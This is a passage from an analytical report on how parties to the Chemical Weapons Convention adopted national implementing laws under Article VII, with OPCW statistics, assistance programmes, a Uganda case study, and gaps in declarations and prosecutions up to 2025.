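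By then the United States had stopped pressing for penalties. In a statement that December, the US government (2006) proposed concentrating on about twenty parties that had organic chemical plants but had not met all their obligations. It wanted to work through cooperation and assistance, "not through punitive measures". It argued that success with those parties would bring virtually all of the world's organic chemical production and trade under national laws. The United States was ranking countries by how much chemical activity their missing laws left uncovered, whereas the OPCW counts every party equally in its tables.

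The Conference softened its language each year. In the OPCW's *Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (November 2007), it noted "with concern" that some parties had still not sent the notices due in 2006. It asked the chair of the Council, together with the Director-General, to contact them, and urged all late parties to act "if possible" before March 2008. It no longer promised to consider "appropriate measures". In the OPCW's *On the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2008), the Conference also dropped the date and the word "imperative". Parties were now to report their steps "on an ongoing basis, as appropriate".

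Part of the reason was a dispute over what the OPCW owed its poorer members. Many developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement wanted an equivalent plan of action for cooperation under Article XI. In another US State Department cable, also titled *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, the American delegation described these countries' continuing efforts to link such a plan to Article VII. Any government that wanted firm language on laws had to take that demand into account.

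In December 2009 the Conference recorded that parties had expressed "different views" on the Secretariat's yearly survey of national laws. Under the OPCW's *On National Implementation Measures of Article VII Obligations* (2009), the Secretariat would split the survey into two reports, one on the criminal bans in paragraph 1 of Article VII and another on most of the practical measures, including National Authorities, declarations and penalties for failing to declare. An annex adds that the duties in the second report "will remain obligations as such", presumably because someone feared that the split would lower their status.

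None of the Conference's decisions on Article VII between 2003 and 2009 contains a sanction. No party lost its vote or its eligibility for the Executive Council under these decisions for lacking a law, and the Conference did not send the Security Council a list of names.

### Two ways of counting the progress

The table combines figures from the OPCW's annual reports, up to the *Report to the Conference of the States Parties at its Fourteenth Session* (2009).

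| | Parties | With a National Authority | With comprehensive legislation | Without comprehensive legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | 154 | 126 (82%) | 51 (33%) | 103 |
| October 2005 | 174 | 147 (84%) | 59 (34%) | 115 |
| November 2006 | 181 | 172 (95%) | 72 (40%) | 109 |
| August 2007 | 182 | 173 (95%) | 77 (42%) | 105 |
| September 2008 | 184 | 177 (96%) | 82 (45%) | 102 |
| August 2009 | 188 | 181 (96%) | 86 (46%) | 102 |

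In its 2007 report, the OPCW stated that 35 parties named a National Authority between the Conferences of 2005 and 2006, but this is probably an error for 25. Only 27 parties lacked an authority in October 2005, and seven more countries joined the convention over the next year, so at most 34 could have named one. Nine of those 34 still had none in November 2006, which leaves 25. This matches the rise in the number of parties with an authority, from 147 to 172.

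The Secretariat thought its own percentages for laws were misleading. Measured against each year's membership, the share of parties with comprehensive legislation rose from 33% in 2003 to 42% in 2007, a gain of 9 percentage points. But 28 countries joined in between, and every newcomer without a law lowered the share. The Secretariat called this a "statistical inaccuracy" and recalculated the 2003 figure using the 182 parties of 2007. This reduced the 2003 figure to 28% (51 of 182) and increased the gain to 14 points.

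The growth in membership was deliberate. In the same week of October 2003, the Council had adopted the OPCW's *Action Plan for the Universality of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), inspired by the goal of bringing in every country within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. Many of the countries still outside were poorly placed to legislate. According to an OPCW paper summarised in Spence (2005), *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*, many small states had not joined because they lacked the money and staff or found the parliamentary work too difficult. Recruiting such countries was therefore likely to make the OPCW's record on national laws look worse.

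The share of members that had reported a complete law rose from 33% to 42%, which is the right measure of how well national laws covered the membership. The rise from 28% to 42% shows how far reported laws had spread within a fixed group of 182 countries, so a country's accession does not count as a setback. But 28% was not the rate of compliance in 2003, because 28 of those countries had not yet joined and had no obligation under the treaty. The calculation also assumes that none of them had an adequate law before joining.

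Neither percentage shows how many of the parties that most needed the plan, the 103 without a complete law in October 2003, went on to complete one. Finding out would require tracking those countries individually, but the totals give an upper limit. The number of parties with complete laws rose by 26 between 2003 and 2007, so at most 26 of the 103, about a quarter, finished in almost four years, unless some parties that had complete laws in 2003 no longer did in 2007. Any complete laws passed by countries that joined after October 2003 lower that limit. Meanwhile, the number of parties without a complete law rose from 103 to 105. Among all 182 countries, inside and outside the treaty, the number without one fell from 131 to 105. The choice of method hardly matters for National Authorities, because the number of parties without one fell from 28 to 9 even as the membership grew.

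More parties also passed partial laws. Of the 105 parties without comprehensive legislation in 2007, 43 had reported some measures. The number of parties that had enacted the Article I bans rose from 92 in 2003 to 118, and the number with a penalty for failing to declare rose from 61 to 89. The Secretariat warned that countries with limited means might pass laws only in the areas that mattered most to them, and such laws would never appear in the count of comprehensive legislation.

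### How much the plan caused

Some of these laws would have come anyway. The number of parties with comprehensive legislation rose by 12 in the year before the Conference adopted the plan, and by one in the plan's first year. The 12 overstates new legislation a little, because the Secretariat's questionnaires and letters of 2002 and 2003 had brought in reports of laws that already existed. Seven more parties had comprehensive legislation by October 2005, another 13 about a year later, and another five by August 2007. This timing is roughly consistent with drafting help in 2004 and 2005 leading to statutes a year or two later. Only nine more parties were added in the following two years, as the Conference gave up setting deadlines. The slowdown may be due to the loss of pressure, the completion of the easier cases, or both.

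In April 2004, six months after the Conference adopted the plan, the UN Security Council also demanded laws, in resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state, whether or not it belongs to the Convention, to adopt and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires controls on related materials, and it asked governments to report to a committee on what they had done. A single criminal statute can satisfy the resolution and much of Article VII, so the date alone does not show whether a parliament that banned chemical weapons in 2006 was responding to the plan or to the resolution.

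Individual governments also applied pressure. In the autumn of 2006, American diplomats delivered the same message from Washington in several capitals. The US State Department's *Morocco Provides Update on CWC National Implementation Obligations* records that an official in Rabat replied that the justice ministry had recently finished the latest draft of Morocco's law. The department's *Demarche on Chemical Weapons Convention, National Implementation Obligations* (2006) reports that an official in Abidjan said the political situation in Côte d'Ivoire greatly complicated approval by the National Assembly. These visits are hard to separate from the plan because they came just before the notices were due in The Hague.

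The evidence that the plan had an effect is stronger for the offices than for the laws. Resolution 1540 has no provision for countries to name a contact point for the OPCW, so it is unlikely to explain why 25 parties did so in the year after the Conference set a deadline for it. Penalties for failing to declare chemicals to the OPCW also serve the Convention directly, but a government might have included them in a bill it was passing mainly to satisfy the Security Council.

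Draft laws are the clearest sign of the plan's effect on legislation. Of the 69 parties that had still reported no law by November 2006, 56 had sent a draft to the Secretariat for comment, received one from it, or prepared one with its staff during a visit.

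## The help offered to countries without laws or offices

A government with no office and no draft law could ask the Secretariat for a technical assistance visit by OPCW staff. According to the OPCW's 2007 description of these visits, the staff helped to set up the National Authority, worked on laws and regulations, explained the Convention's requirements and trained the people who would run the new office. The content of each visit depended on what the government wanted, which might be a workshop for its ministries or help with a bill.

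### Writing the law

Drafters could copy from the prototype statute in the 1998 manual, and later from the OPCW's model decree and its legislation kit, a collection of sample provisions. The OPCW also lists an internship for legal drafters and National Authority staff among its programmes.

Once a government has drafted legislation, it can send the draft to the Secretariat in The Hague. Staff there compare each provision with the Convention, point out gaps, and check that the draft covers all seven initial measures. In some countries the first task is to find out which laws already exist. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), some National Authorities do not know all of their own country's rules, partly because other ministries may not tell them about changes. The Secretariat helps them draw up an inventory of existing laws.

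The Secretariat sometimes follows its written comments on a draft law with a national legislative review forum, where its staff and delegates chosen by the government go through the comments together. It held one for Sao Tome and Principe and one for Namibia in the year to July 2025. Each forum ended with an agreement to revise the draft, but both countries still had only partial laws at the end of that period.

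Even a complete law has to be kept up to date. Changes to Schedule 1 took effect in June 2020. A country that had copied the old list into its statute might have to amend the statute, but one whose statute refers to the Convention's list might not. Uganda's act, as printed in The Uganda Gazette, allows for this by defining "Convention" to include any later amendments that bind Uganda. The Secretariat also advises governments on such updates.

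Governments can also get free drafting help from VERTIC, an organization outside the OPCW. *Legislative assistance to implement the CWC* describes this help, which VERTIC gives remotely or in the country's capital, in coordination with the OPCW. VERTIC's lawyers may propose amending existing laws, passing a separate law on chemical weapons, or passing an "omnibus" law that covers several treaties on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An omnibus law can save a parliament from debating several technical bills, but the OPCW has found that countries that put the bans into a broad text such as a general penal code cannot always fit in all of the Convention's definitions.

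National Authorities also learn from one another. In the OPCW's mentorship programme, an office with a good record exchanges visits with one that needs support. The offices of India and Kenya, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the United States and Guatemala exchanged visits in 2024 and 2025. Kenya had no law and Guatemala only a partial one, but Malaysia and Sri Lanka had complete laws. The partners also discuss inspections, chemical safety and trade controls, so a mentorship is not necessarily meant to produce a law.

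### Getting it through parliament

The OPCW probably moved gradually from what it calls a "one-size-fits-all" approach to a "tailor-made" one. The Secretariat already called its help "tailored" in 2007, and in 2009 the European Union agreed to pay for visits designed case by case. The OPCW says the criteria it adopted in 2013 helped it make the change. They gave its staff a checklist of what each country lacked.

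The OPCW made a clearer change in whom it tried to reach. In the early years its staff worked mainly with the officials who wrote draft laws. They handled more than 100 drafts in the two years to October 2005, but in the year to July 2025 they reviewed texts for only six countries. Numbers of drafts and countries aren't directly comparable, but the fall is still large. One likely reason is that nearly every country without a law now has some sort of draft. Many of these countries need a minister or committee chair who will put the bill on the agenda.

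Several National Authorities had complained that other institutions in their own countries would not cooperate, mainly because those institutions knew little about the Convention. In *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/259* (2015), the Council of the European Union agreed to fund "advocacy" plans for the National Authorities, with publicity materials, information kits and draft action plans, to be tried out in Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean.

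In the same year the OPCW received the first delegation under its Influential Visitors Programme, which brings decision makers to The Hague for three days. The OPCW's *Call for Expressions of Interest for the Influential Visitors Programme* (2025) sets out the current rules. A country qualifies if it has no law or only a partial one, and if a draft covering all the initial measures has been formally tabled or is about to be. Its government must describe the state of the bill, list what it has done to promote the bill, and explain how a visit would help. If the Secretariat agrees, the National Authority nominates up to five people. One is a senior member of its own staff, and the others might be ministers, members of parliament, committee chairs or heads of industry associations. The OPCW pays for their travel, meals and hotel, and in return asks them for a road map for passing the bill.

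Because only a National Authority can nominate visitors, a country must have an office before it can get this help with its law. The programme is also small. The visit by the Marshall Islands in July 2025 was its seventh session in just over ten years.

The OPCW has also made the case for these laws to larger groups. At a conference in April 2025 for African countries without complete laws, delegates acted out scenarios to see how a missing law would affect a prosecution, and practised answering people who think their country does not need such a law. The OPCW also approaches legislators through the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of 180 national parliaments. According to the OPCW (2024), more than 700 members of parliament attended the union's 2024 assembly.

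The table gives the OPCW's figures for August 2024 to July 2025.

| Kind of help | Stage of the law | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Review of legal texts | Draft or existing law | 6 countries |
| Legislative review forum | Draft with the Secretariat's comments | 2 countries |
| Regional conference | No complete law | 23 African countries |
| Mentorship | Any | 5 new partnerships among 10 countries |
| Influential Visitors Programme | Bill at or near formal tabling | 1 country, 4 decision makers |

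The OPCW says the focus of its ordinary training courses has gradually shifted from preparing laws to subjects such as customs and laboratory analysis. These subjects are useful to a country whether or not it has a statute.

### Who pays

Other governments supplement the Secretariat's own budget for this help. They have given money, hosted courses and sent their own experts on visits.

The European Union has contributed since November 2004, first through three Joint Actions and then through a series of Council Decisions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2009/569/CFSP* (2009) provided €2.11 million, to be spent within 18 months of a financing agreement, to help parties meet their obligations and to encourage other countries to join. The 2015 decision provided €2,528,069 over 36 months, which lowered the yearly rate from about €1.4 million to about €840,000. It also added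 aims such as preparing for chemical attacks and keeping up with new science. More recently, the OPCW announced an EU contribution of €5.35 million, again partly to help countries implement the Convention.

Only part of this money was for laws. In 2009 the EU also paid for a meeting of the OPCW's scientific advisers and for visits to plants that destroy chemical weapons. In 2015 it paid for laboratory courses, youth outreach and video documentaries. The items closest to legislation that year were advocacy plans, mentorships, assessments of National Authorities and a legal workshop for the Caribbean and Central America. Neither decision gives a separate sum for such work in its main text, so dividing the total by the number of new laws would not show what each law cost.

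Counts of activities have the same problem. The OPCW (2024) reports 67 capacity-building activities that year under its programme for Africa, but that programme also covers laboratory skills, industry and chemical emergencies. In November 2016, for example, British, Czech and American experts trained 45 people from five East African countries in emergency response in Jinja, Uganda. The course may well have been valuable, but it was not meant to produce a law in any of those countries.

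### Uganda, 2001 to 2016

Uganda ratified the Convention in November 2001 and set up an interim National Authority the next year, but its law took another 13 years. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Mirjam Blaak Sow*, Blaak Sow (2016) gave the Executive Council an unusually frank explanation for the delay.

Officials in Uganda first argued over what to call the bill. They also had to explain why the National Authority was not in the defence ministry, since people associate chemical weapons with the army. The government had put it in a ministry whose inspectors, many of them trained chemists, already visited factories. In 2008 a team of legal experts from the OPCW came to explain to members of parliament why the country needed a law, and the Secretariat also trained the people drafting it. But parliament's term ended before it passed the bill, and after the 2011 election the National Authority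 had to start again with new members of parliament.

By December 2014 Uganda's cabinet had approved a bill. Rukutana (2014), in *Statement by the Hon. Mwesigwa Rukutana*, told the Conference that the bill was before parliament and would "very soon" become law. It had its first reading on 20 February 2015. That April the Speaker of Parliament, Rebecca Kadaga, led the first delegation of the Influential Visitors Programme to The Hague. The delegation, which included three members of the legal affairs committee and the minister responsible for the National Authority, agreed on a plan to pass the bill by December. In August, OPCW staff held a workshop for 190 members of parliament in the parliament building in Kampala.

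The official record of the debate, the Parliament of Uganda's *Thursday, 12 November 2015* (2015), shows how the bill reached the floor. Kadaga opened the sitting by listing the bills the House would deal with between 18 and 26 November, before it broke up for the general election. The toxic chemicals bill was on the list, but the House took it up about half an hour later. Nathan Nandala-Mafabi, an opposition member who had been reading the 250-page text, objected that the ministry's budget contained no money for it. Kadaga replied that the House should do its "work of making the law" and could delay the date on which it took effect.

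Most of the speakers were thinking of more everyday dangers than nerve gas. The committee that had examined the bill was worried about terrorism, porous borders and acid attacks. One member complained that the police were using pepper spray that had expired in 2013. Others brought up pesticides in food, industrial waste and old cars from Japan. Nandala-Mafabi added second-hand refrigerators and a telephone with four SIM cards. According to Blaak Sow, parliament passed the bill that day. The president signed it on 18 December, and it took effect on 12 February 2016. In July the National Authority was still working on the detailed regulations.

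Ugandan officials gave the visit to The Hague much of the credit. Pius Bigirimana, the top civil servant in the ministry responsible, told the Conference that members of parliament understood the Convention's aims only after the programme (his speech is reprinted in The Observer's *Prohibition of chemical weapons is a great move*). But the visit cannot have prompted the bill, because the cabinet had approved it and parliament had given it a first reading before the delegation left Uganda.

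It probably helped the bill pass in time that Kadaga, the Speaker, had herself made the plan to finish by December. Two of the other bills on her list that afternoon dated from 2011 and 2013, while the toxic chemicals bill passed less than nine months after its first reading. An election was coming, and Nandala-Mafabi said that more than 100 members had already lost their party primaries. If the bill had lapsed again, the National Authority would have had to persuade another parliament. The Uganda National Bureau of Standards had also campaigned for the bill, Kandwanaho reported in a statement to the Conference.

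### Drafts that stalled

Antigua and Barbuda started much faster. It joined the Convention in September 2005, and by July 2006 a bill had already had its first reading. The government expected a debate that August, according to the OPCW. Yet 17 years later the country still had only a partial law and a draft "under development and consideration", according to information from 2023 in the OPCW's table for July 2025. Parliament may have dropped the 2006 bill or passed a weaker version, and the later draft may be based on that bill or be entirely new.

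The Niger, which has belonged to the Convention since 1997, and the Gambia, which has belonged since 1998, both told the OPCW in the year to July 2025 that they were no longer pursuing their earlier draft laws and would begin new ones. The OPCW gives no reasons. Its country table does not distinguish countries that are starting over from those that are about to vote. It lists the Niger and the Gambia as having no law but a draft "under development and consideration", the same description it gives the Marshall Islands, whose bill was far enough along for its leaders to visit The Hague.

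In the same year, the OPCW changed Samoa's status from a partial law to a complete one after reviewing the country's latest submission and legal framework. The OPCW says its closer contact with Pacific governments contributed to Samoa sending in an update, but it does not say that Samoa had just passed a new act. Help of this kind can raise the number of complete laws on record even if no parliament has passed a new one.

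### Measuring the effect

No published evaluation appears to compare countries that received help with similar countries that did not. The evaluations that the EU requires rely largely on the OPCW's own reporting. Under both the 2009 and 2015 decisions, the Secretariat reports on its own work, EU officials use those reports to write their own, and the Council of the European Union bases its evaluation on the officials' reports.

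The EU also set goals that the OPCW could meet without any country passing a new law, so even the Gambia's abandoned draft might count as a success. In 2009 the EU wanted National Authorities to have "enhanced their capacity to draft" legislation. In 2015 it wanted more countries to be able to "process and draft legislation for subsequent approval".

The OPCW's Office of Internal Oversight carries out audits and evaluations. The OPCW adopted an evaluation policy in 2012 but did not publish it, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a profile by the United Nations Evaluation Group (UNEG). The OPCW (2020) lists six assignments for the office in 2019, none of which dealt with help for countries without laws. They covered official travel, recruitment, confidentiality in one inspection unit, software licences, computer security and the OPCW's committees.

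A fair comparison would be difficult in any case, because countries do not receive help at random. Governments usually have to ask for it, and those that ask probably want a law more than those that do not. The Influential Visitors Programme accepts only countries with a bill at or near tabling. Many of these would pass their bills anyway, so a high success rate would be weak evidence that the three days in The Hague helped. Regional conferences have the opposite bias, because the OPCW invites countries that have failed to finish a law, some for more than 25 years. A poor record afterwards might reflect how hard those cases were.

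There are also few unassisted countries to compare with those that got help. By late 2006, all but 13 of the parties that had reported no law had worked with the Secretariat on a draft. Those 13 were unlikely to be typical, since some were probably too unstable to ask for help.

Timing also makes the help hard to evaluate. In 2011, three years after the OPCW's training, Uganda had a lapsed bill and a new parliament, and an evaluator might have called the training a failure. By 2016 it had an act, which an evaluator might have credited to the most recent visit. The earlier training could also have helped, if some of the same officials kept working on the bill, but it is impossible to tell how much from the dates alone.

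A more informative test would compare countries at the same stage. Evaluators could take every country whose government has sent a complete bill to parliament, record whether and when its leaders went to The Hague, and measure how long each parliament then took to vote. They would need to allow for elections, and for governments that applied because they already expected to win the vote. The result would be rough, because there have been only seven sessions so far. But the OPCW knows which countries came and when, and could start by publishing those dates next to the dates of any laws that followed.

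## 2009 to 2026: who still lacks laws, and what that costs

After 2009 the Conference set no more target dates for national laws, but the Secretariat still counted the laws every year. In 2013 the parties gave it new criteria for the count because they considered the old ones "obsolete and ineffective", as the OPCW puts it.

### The criteria of 2013

The OPCW does not explain what was wrong with the old test, but two faults are fairly obvious. The test required even countries with no chemical plants to punish firms for failing to report declarable activities, and its headline figure grouped countries with partial laws together with those that had none.

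The new criteria separate what every party needs from what only some need. Every party, including one with no chemical weapons and no declarable plants, needs seven initial measures:

- definitions of the Convention's main terms
- controls on scheduled and other toxic chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports of scheduled ones
- bans on the activities that the treaty forbids
- penalties for breaking the law
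- application of the criminal law to citizens abroad
- a legal basis for issuing detailed regulations
- a National Authority

Under the Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A cylinder of chlorine can therefore be a water treatment supply or a chemical weapon, and a court needs the treaty's definitions in national law to tell which. If the law also provides a legal basis for regulations, a ministry can set forms, thresholds and filing dates without going back to parliament each time.

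Parties with declarable plants also need additional measures, including rules for declaring the plants, licences for Schedule 1 production, yearly reports on what firms make, access for inspectors and protection for trade secrets. A party can therefore have all seven initial measures and still lack the power to get an inspector into a factory. This would matter little in a country without declarable plants, such as Tuvalu, but the OPCW notes that some parties with such plants have not reported their additional measures.

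Because the test changed, the figures from before and after 2013 are not directly comparable. In August 2009 the Secretariat counted 86 parties with comprehensive legislation, and in 2013 it counted 107 with all the initial measures. Some of the 21 additional parties presumably passed laws in between, but others may have met only the new test, and some parties that met the old test may have failed the new one.

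### Where things stood in July 2025

The OPCW's figures under the new criteria run as follows.

| | 2013 | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 189 | 193 | 193 |
| All initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| Some initial measures | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| No legislation reported | 47 | 29 | 27 |
| At least one additional measure | 93 | 125 | 126 |

By July 2025, every party except Somalia had a National Authority, but only 130 of the 193 parties (67%) had reported the minimum set of laws. The 27 parties in the bottom group include some that told the OPCW they had no law and some that had sent no information about one.

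| Region | Parties | All initial measures | Some | None reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 |

More than half of the African parties lack a complete law, and Africa accounts for 16 of the 27 parties with no law at all. Kenya, Eswatini, Equatorial Guinea and the Niger are among those 16, although they have been parties since the Convention took effect. The three western parties that lag behind are Andorra, Iceland and San Marino. In Asia, the parties furthest behind are mostly Pacific islands, along with Afghanistan and Syria.

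Of the 27 with no law, only Eritrea and Papua New Guinea had not told the OPCW of a draft.

A typical partial law seems to ban chemical weapons at home but do little to control trade or what citizens do in other countries. If all 130 parties in the top group have every measure in full, then 20 of the 36 parties with partial laws can punish the core offences, such as making or using a chemical weapon, but only nine can punish breaches of the rules on scheduled chemicals, and only two apply their criminal law fully to citizens abroad.

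### Two parties a year

From 2013 to 2025 the number of parties with all the initial measures rose by 23, or just under two a year. At that rate, the remaining 63 would not all have them until about 2058.

This illustrates how slow the pace has been, but it is a poor forecast because the pace has changed before. Under the old criteria, the count rose by 35 in the six years to 2009, or almost six a year. The 63 parties are also at very different stages. Iceland may need only a few amendments, whereas Somalia has no National Authority and has told the OPCW that it will start a new draft. If the easier cases finished first, the rest will probably take longer than the average so far. But many of the remaining countries are small states in the same few regions, and a shared model bill might help several of them pass laws in a couple of years.

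The starting figure of 107 parties is doubtful too. In 2013, according to the OPCW, only 94 parties had reported a full definition of toxic chemicals, and only 95 had a legal basis for regulations. Both are among the seven initial measures, so it is hard to see how 107 parties could have had them all. The Secretariat may have credited some of them for general clauses that adopt a treaty's definitions, or may have relied on information that did not fit its new forms. If the true figure was no higher than 94, at least 36 parties completed the seven measures in twelve years, and at that rate the other 63 would need at most 21 years.

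New members also do not explain the slow pace, though they partly did before 2009. Only four countries joined after the 2013 count: Syria, Myanmar, Angola and the State of Palestine. None of them has a complete law, but neither do 59 parties that were already members in 2013. The OPCW counted 82 parties without a complete law in 2013, so a little over a quarter of them finished in the next twelve years, assuming no party went from a complete law to an incomplete one.

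Even the latest rise of two may not reflect two new laws, since the Philippines, like Samoa, moved into the top group after the OPCW reviewed its file.

### How much the figures can bear

The figures depend on governments describing their own laws. On 17 March 2025 the Secretariat asked every party for an update and enclosed two forms, one for the initial measures and one for the additional ones. If a party did not answer, the Secretariat generally left its status unchanged. By the end of July it had 136 replies, from 70% of the parties.

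Of the 27 parties with no law, only nine replied to the letter: the Bahamas, Eswatini, Kenya, Libya, Malawi, the Marshall Islands, the Niger, Sierra Leone and Tuvalu. Of the 18 that did not reply, only Somalia lacked a National Authority, the one body whose purpose is to correspond with the OPCW.

Some of those offices were in touch with the OPCW in other ways. The OPCW has information from 2025 on Chad, Eritrea, the Gambia, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique, although it does not list them among the parties that sent updates. Its information on others is much older. It lists Equatorial Guinea as having a draft "under development and consideration", but its last update on the country dates from 2007. Its last update on Haiti dates from 2016 and its last on Benin from 2017. Nine parties have never made an Article VII(5) submission, and eight of them have a National Authority.

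Syria is another reason to be careful with the count of offices. Its government fell in December 2024, and the Secretariat had to make contact with the new authorities. In July 2025 the OPCW still counted Syria among the 192 parties with an office. The new government did not report a new National Authority until that October, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

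Some of the information on the top group is also old. Kiribati and Niue last updated theirs in 2010, the Comoros in 2011 and Lesotho in 2012. The OPCW lists all four as having every initial measure, although the parties did not agree on those measures until 2013. The four countries' laws may well be adequate, but their governments do not appear to have filled in the form that the other parties now use.

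Recent information can also be wrong. In the year to July 2025, several governments reported less complete laws than they had reported in earlier years. When the Secretariat asked about the discrepancies, some changed their answers. The OPCW attributes the contradictions to poor record keeping. It says an online form introduced in 2020 makes them easier to catch, but only 40% of the 2025 submissions used the form.

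These errors can bias the count in either direction. A country that stopped reporting in 2017 may have passed a law since, which would make the gap smaller than it looks. But replies to the Secretariat's letters rose from 53 in 2014 to 136 in 2025, so some of the apparent progress since 2013 could be older laws that governments had not reported before.

According to the OPCW, 177 parties had rules for the initial declarations of industrial plants in 2013, when only 142 parties had any legislation. For 2025, it lists 159 parties with such rules but only 126 with any additional measure. The figures of 177 and 159 make no sense as counts of laws. They may count parties that had sent an initial declaration, whether or not they had a law on it.

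### New nerve agents on Schedule 1

In November 2019 the Conference added chemicals to Schedule 1 for the first time. They included the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The additions bound every party from 7 June 2020. They tested whether countries keep their laws up to date, which the yearly totals do not measure.

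Five years later, 82 parties had given effect to the change and 12 were working on it. The other 99 had not done so or had not told the OPCW. The 82 include countries whose statutes refer directly to the Convention's list and so needed no amendment.

The 99 include all 27 parties with no legislation, which had no list to update, and at most 36 with partial laws. The remaining 36 or more must therefore have all seven initial measures. In Eastern Europe, where every party has a complete law, 12 of the 23 parties had updated their lists or needed no amendment, four had started and seven were unaccounted for.

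Even if a country's list is outdated, its ban on chemical weapons covers Novichok agents as long as its law defines chemical weapons as the Convention does. But the outdated list leaves a gap in routine controls. A laboratory may not need a licence to make a few grams of a newly listed agent, and the government may have no legal basis for demanding the 30 days' notice that the treaty requires before most shipments.

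It's hard to say how many of the 99 are really missing laws, because the OPCW groups countries that haven't passed the laws with countries that haven't reported them. Only 22 parties sent information on the subject in the year to July 2025.

### Late and missing declarations

The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists the parties that met the yearly deadline of 31 March. Sixty-six parties declared activities for 2025 on time, and another six sent "nil" declarations, which report that there is nothing to declare. The year before, 76 parties in all were on time.

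The OPCW also lists the parties that declared late for 2024, up to the end of March 2026. The table shows those parties and the state of each one's law in July 2025.

| Law in July 2025 | Parties | Declared activities for 2024 | Late | Nil declaration | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 130 | 77 | 15 | 9 | 44 |
| Some | 36 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 23 |
| None reported | 27 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

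The "late" column covers only parties that had activities to declare. About a fifth of those with complete laws were late, compared with six of the 11 with partial laws. Ten of the 15 late parties with complete laws filed within a month of the deadline, and Belgium, Iraq and Latvia missed it by a day, while all six with partial laws were more than a month late. Kuwait sent its figures on 30 March 2026, a day short of a year late.

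The numbers are small, and countries with partial laws also tend to have smaller offices, so the law itself may not be the cause. A complete law does not guarantee that a government reports on time. Belgium, which has one, was also late with its plans for Schedule 1, 2 and 3 sites in 2026. Guatemala, with only a partial law, was 43 days late for 2024 but on time for 2025.

Kenya and Libya were the only two countries without a law that submitted declarations, and both did so on time. Kenya gave national figures for Schedule 3 chemicals and updated its list of organic chemical plants, and Libya updated its list of plants. A government can therefore collect some data without an implementing act, perhaps by using its customs and factory rules, but outsiders have less reason to trust that the figures are complete.

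The last column is the hardest to interpret. Three-quarters of the parties without complete laws sent nothing for 2024, compared with a third of those with complete laws. Many of them probably had nothing to declare, but the OPCW can't tell whether a country that sent nothing has no importers of scheduled chemicals or has never been able to find out.

### Trade figures that do not match

In July 2025, 133 parties had full rules for reporting transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals, and 134 had them for Schedule 3. About 60 parties lacked full rules for each schedule. Any of these parties may have no import figure to compare with an exporter's declaration, as in the example of the thiodiglycol sold near the port.

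The exporting country may check its records and find nothing wrong, but the Secretariat still does not know whether the buyer simply never filled in a form or had a reason to hide the purchase. Suspicious discrepancies are harder to notice when innocent ones are common.

Late declarations make this worse. Until Kuwait submitted its national totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals for 2024, the Secretariat had nothing to compare with what other countries said they had shipped there. A discrepancy over a consignment from January 2024 could have gone unnoticed for more than two years, compared with the fifteen months the treaty's timetable already allows.

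### Offences that prosecutors cannot charge

By July 2025, 150 parties had reported full penalties for breaking the core bans on chemical weapons, up from 86 in 2003. The OPCW points out that this is well above the 130 parties with all the initial measures, so some parties can prosecute without having the full set. In the other 43 parties, 27 with no law and 16 with partial laws, prosecutors may have no specific offence to charge.

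States without these laws could still prosecute someone who killed people with nerve gas, since that is murder everywhere. They would have trouble prosecuting someone who had made, bought or brokered the chemicals if nobody had yet been hurt.

The offences available to prosecutors affect what they must prove, as a Dutch case shows. In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol for making mustard gas. The sales ended before the Convention existed, so Dutch prosecutors could not use the laws that implement it. They charged him with complicity in Iraq's war crimes, and had to prove that he knew what Iraq was doing with the chemical. A court in The Hague sentenced him to 15 years in December 2005, some two decades after the trade began.

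The second case was much simpler. In February 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian firms over exports to Syria between 2014 and 2016 that included 168 tonnes of isopropanol, an ordinary solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin. Isopropanol is not on the Convention's schedules, but European Union sanctions on Syria required the firms to have export licences, which they had not obtained. Nobody had to prove that the isopropanol became a weapon, or that the firms thought it would.

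If a country makes unlicensed trade in scheduled chemicals a crime, its prosecutors can bring a case like the one in Antwerp. By July 2025, 139 parties had reported full penalties for breaking the treaty's rules on scheduled chemicals. In the other 54, a trader like van Anraat might escape prosecution unless the authorities could tie him to an atrocity. Only 132 parties had fully extended their criminal law to citizens abroad, so in many countries he could also avoid prosecution at home by trading from abroad.

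### Does it matter if there is no industry?

Most of the countries without laws have very little chemical industry, so their missing laws may matter little. Judged by where the most dangerous chemicals are made, the gap in national laws has almost closed. According to the OPCW's lists for 2026, 24 parties declared plans for Schedule 1 facilities, and 41 reported on Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant sites, including four that expected no activity. Every one of these parties has all seven initial measures.

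The chemical activity declared by parties without complete laws looks modest. Of the 13 such parties that declared activities for 2024, only Kuwait reported on a Schedule 2 plant site. Kuwait, Ecuador, Kenya, Libya, Myanmar and Venezuela updated their lists of organic chemical plants. The other seven, among them Nigeria and Bahrain, declared only national totals for scheduled chemicals. In 2006 the United States wanted to concentrate on about twenty parties that had organic chemical plants and unmet obligations. The two groups are defined slightly differently, but the problem that worried the United States seems to have shrunk.

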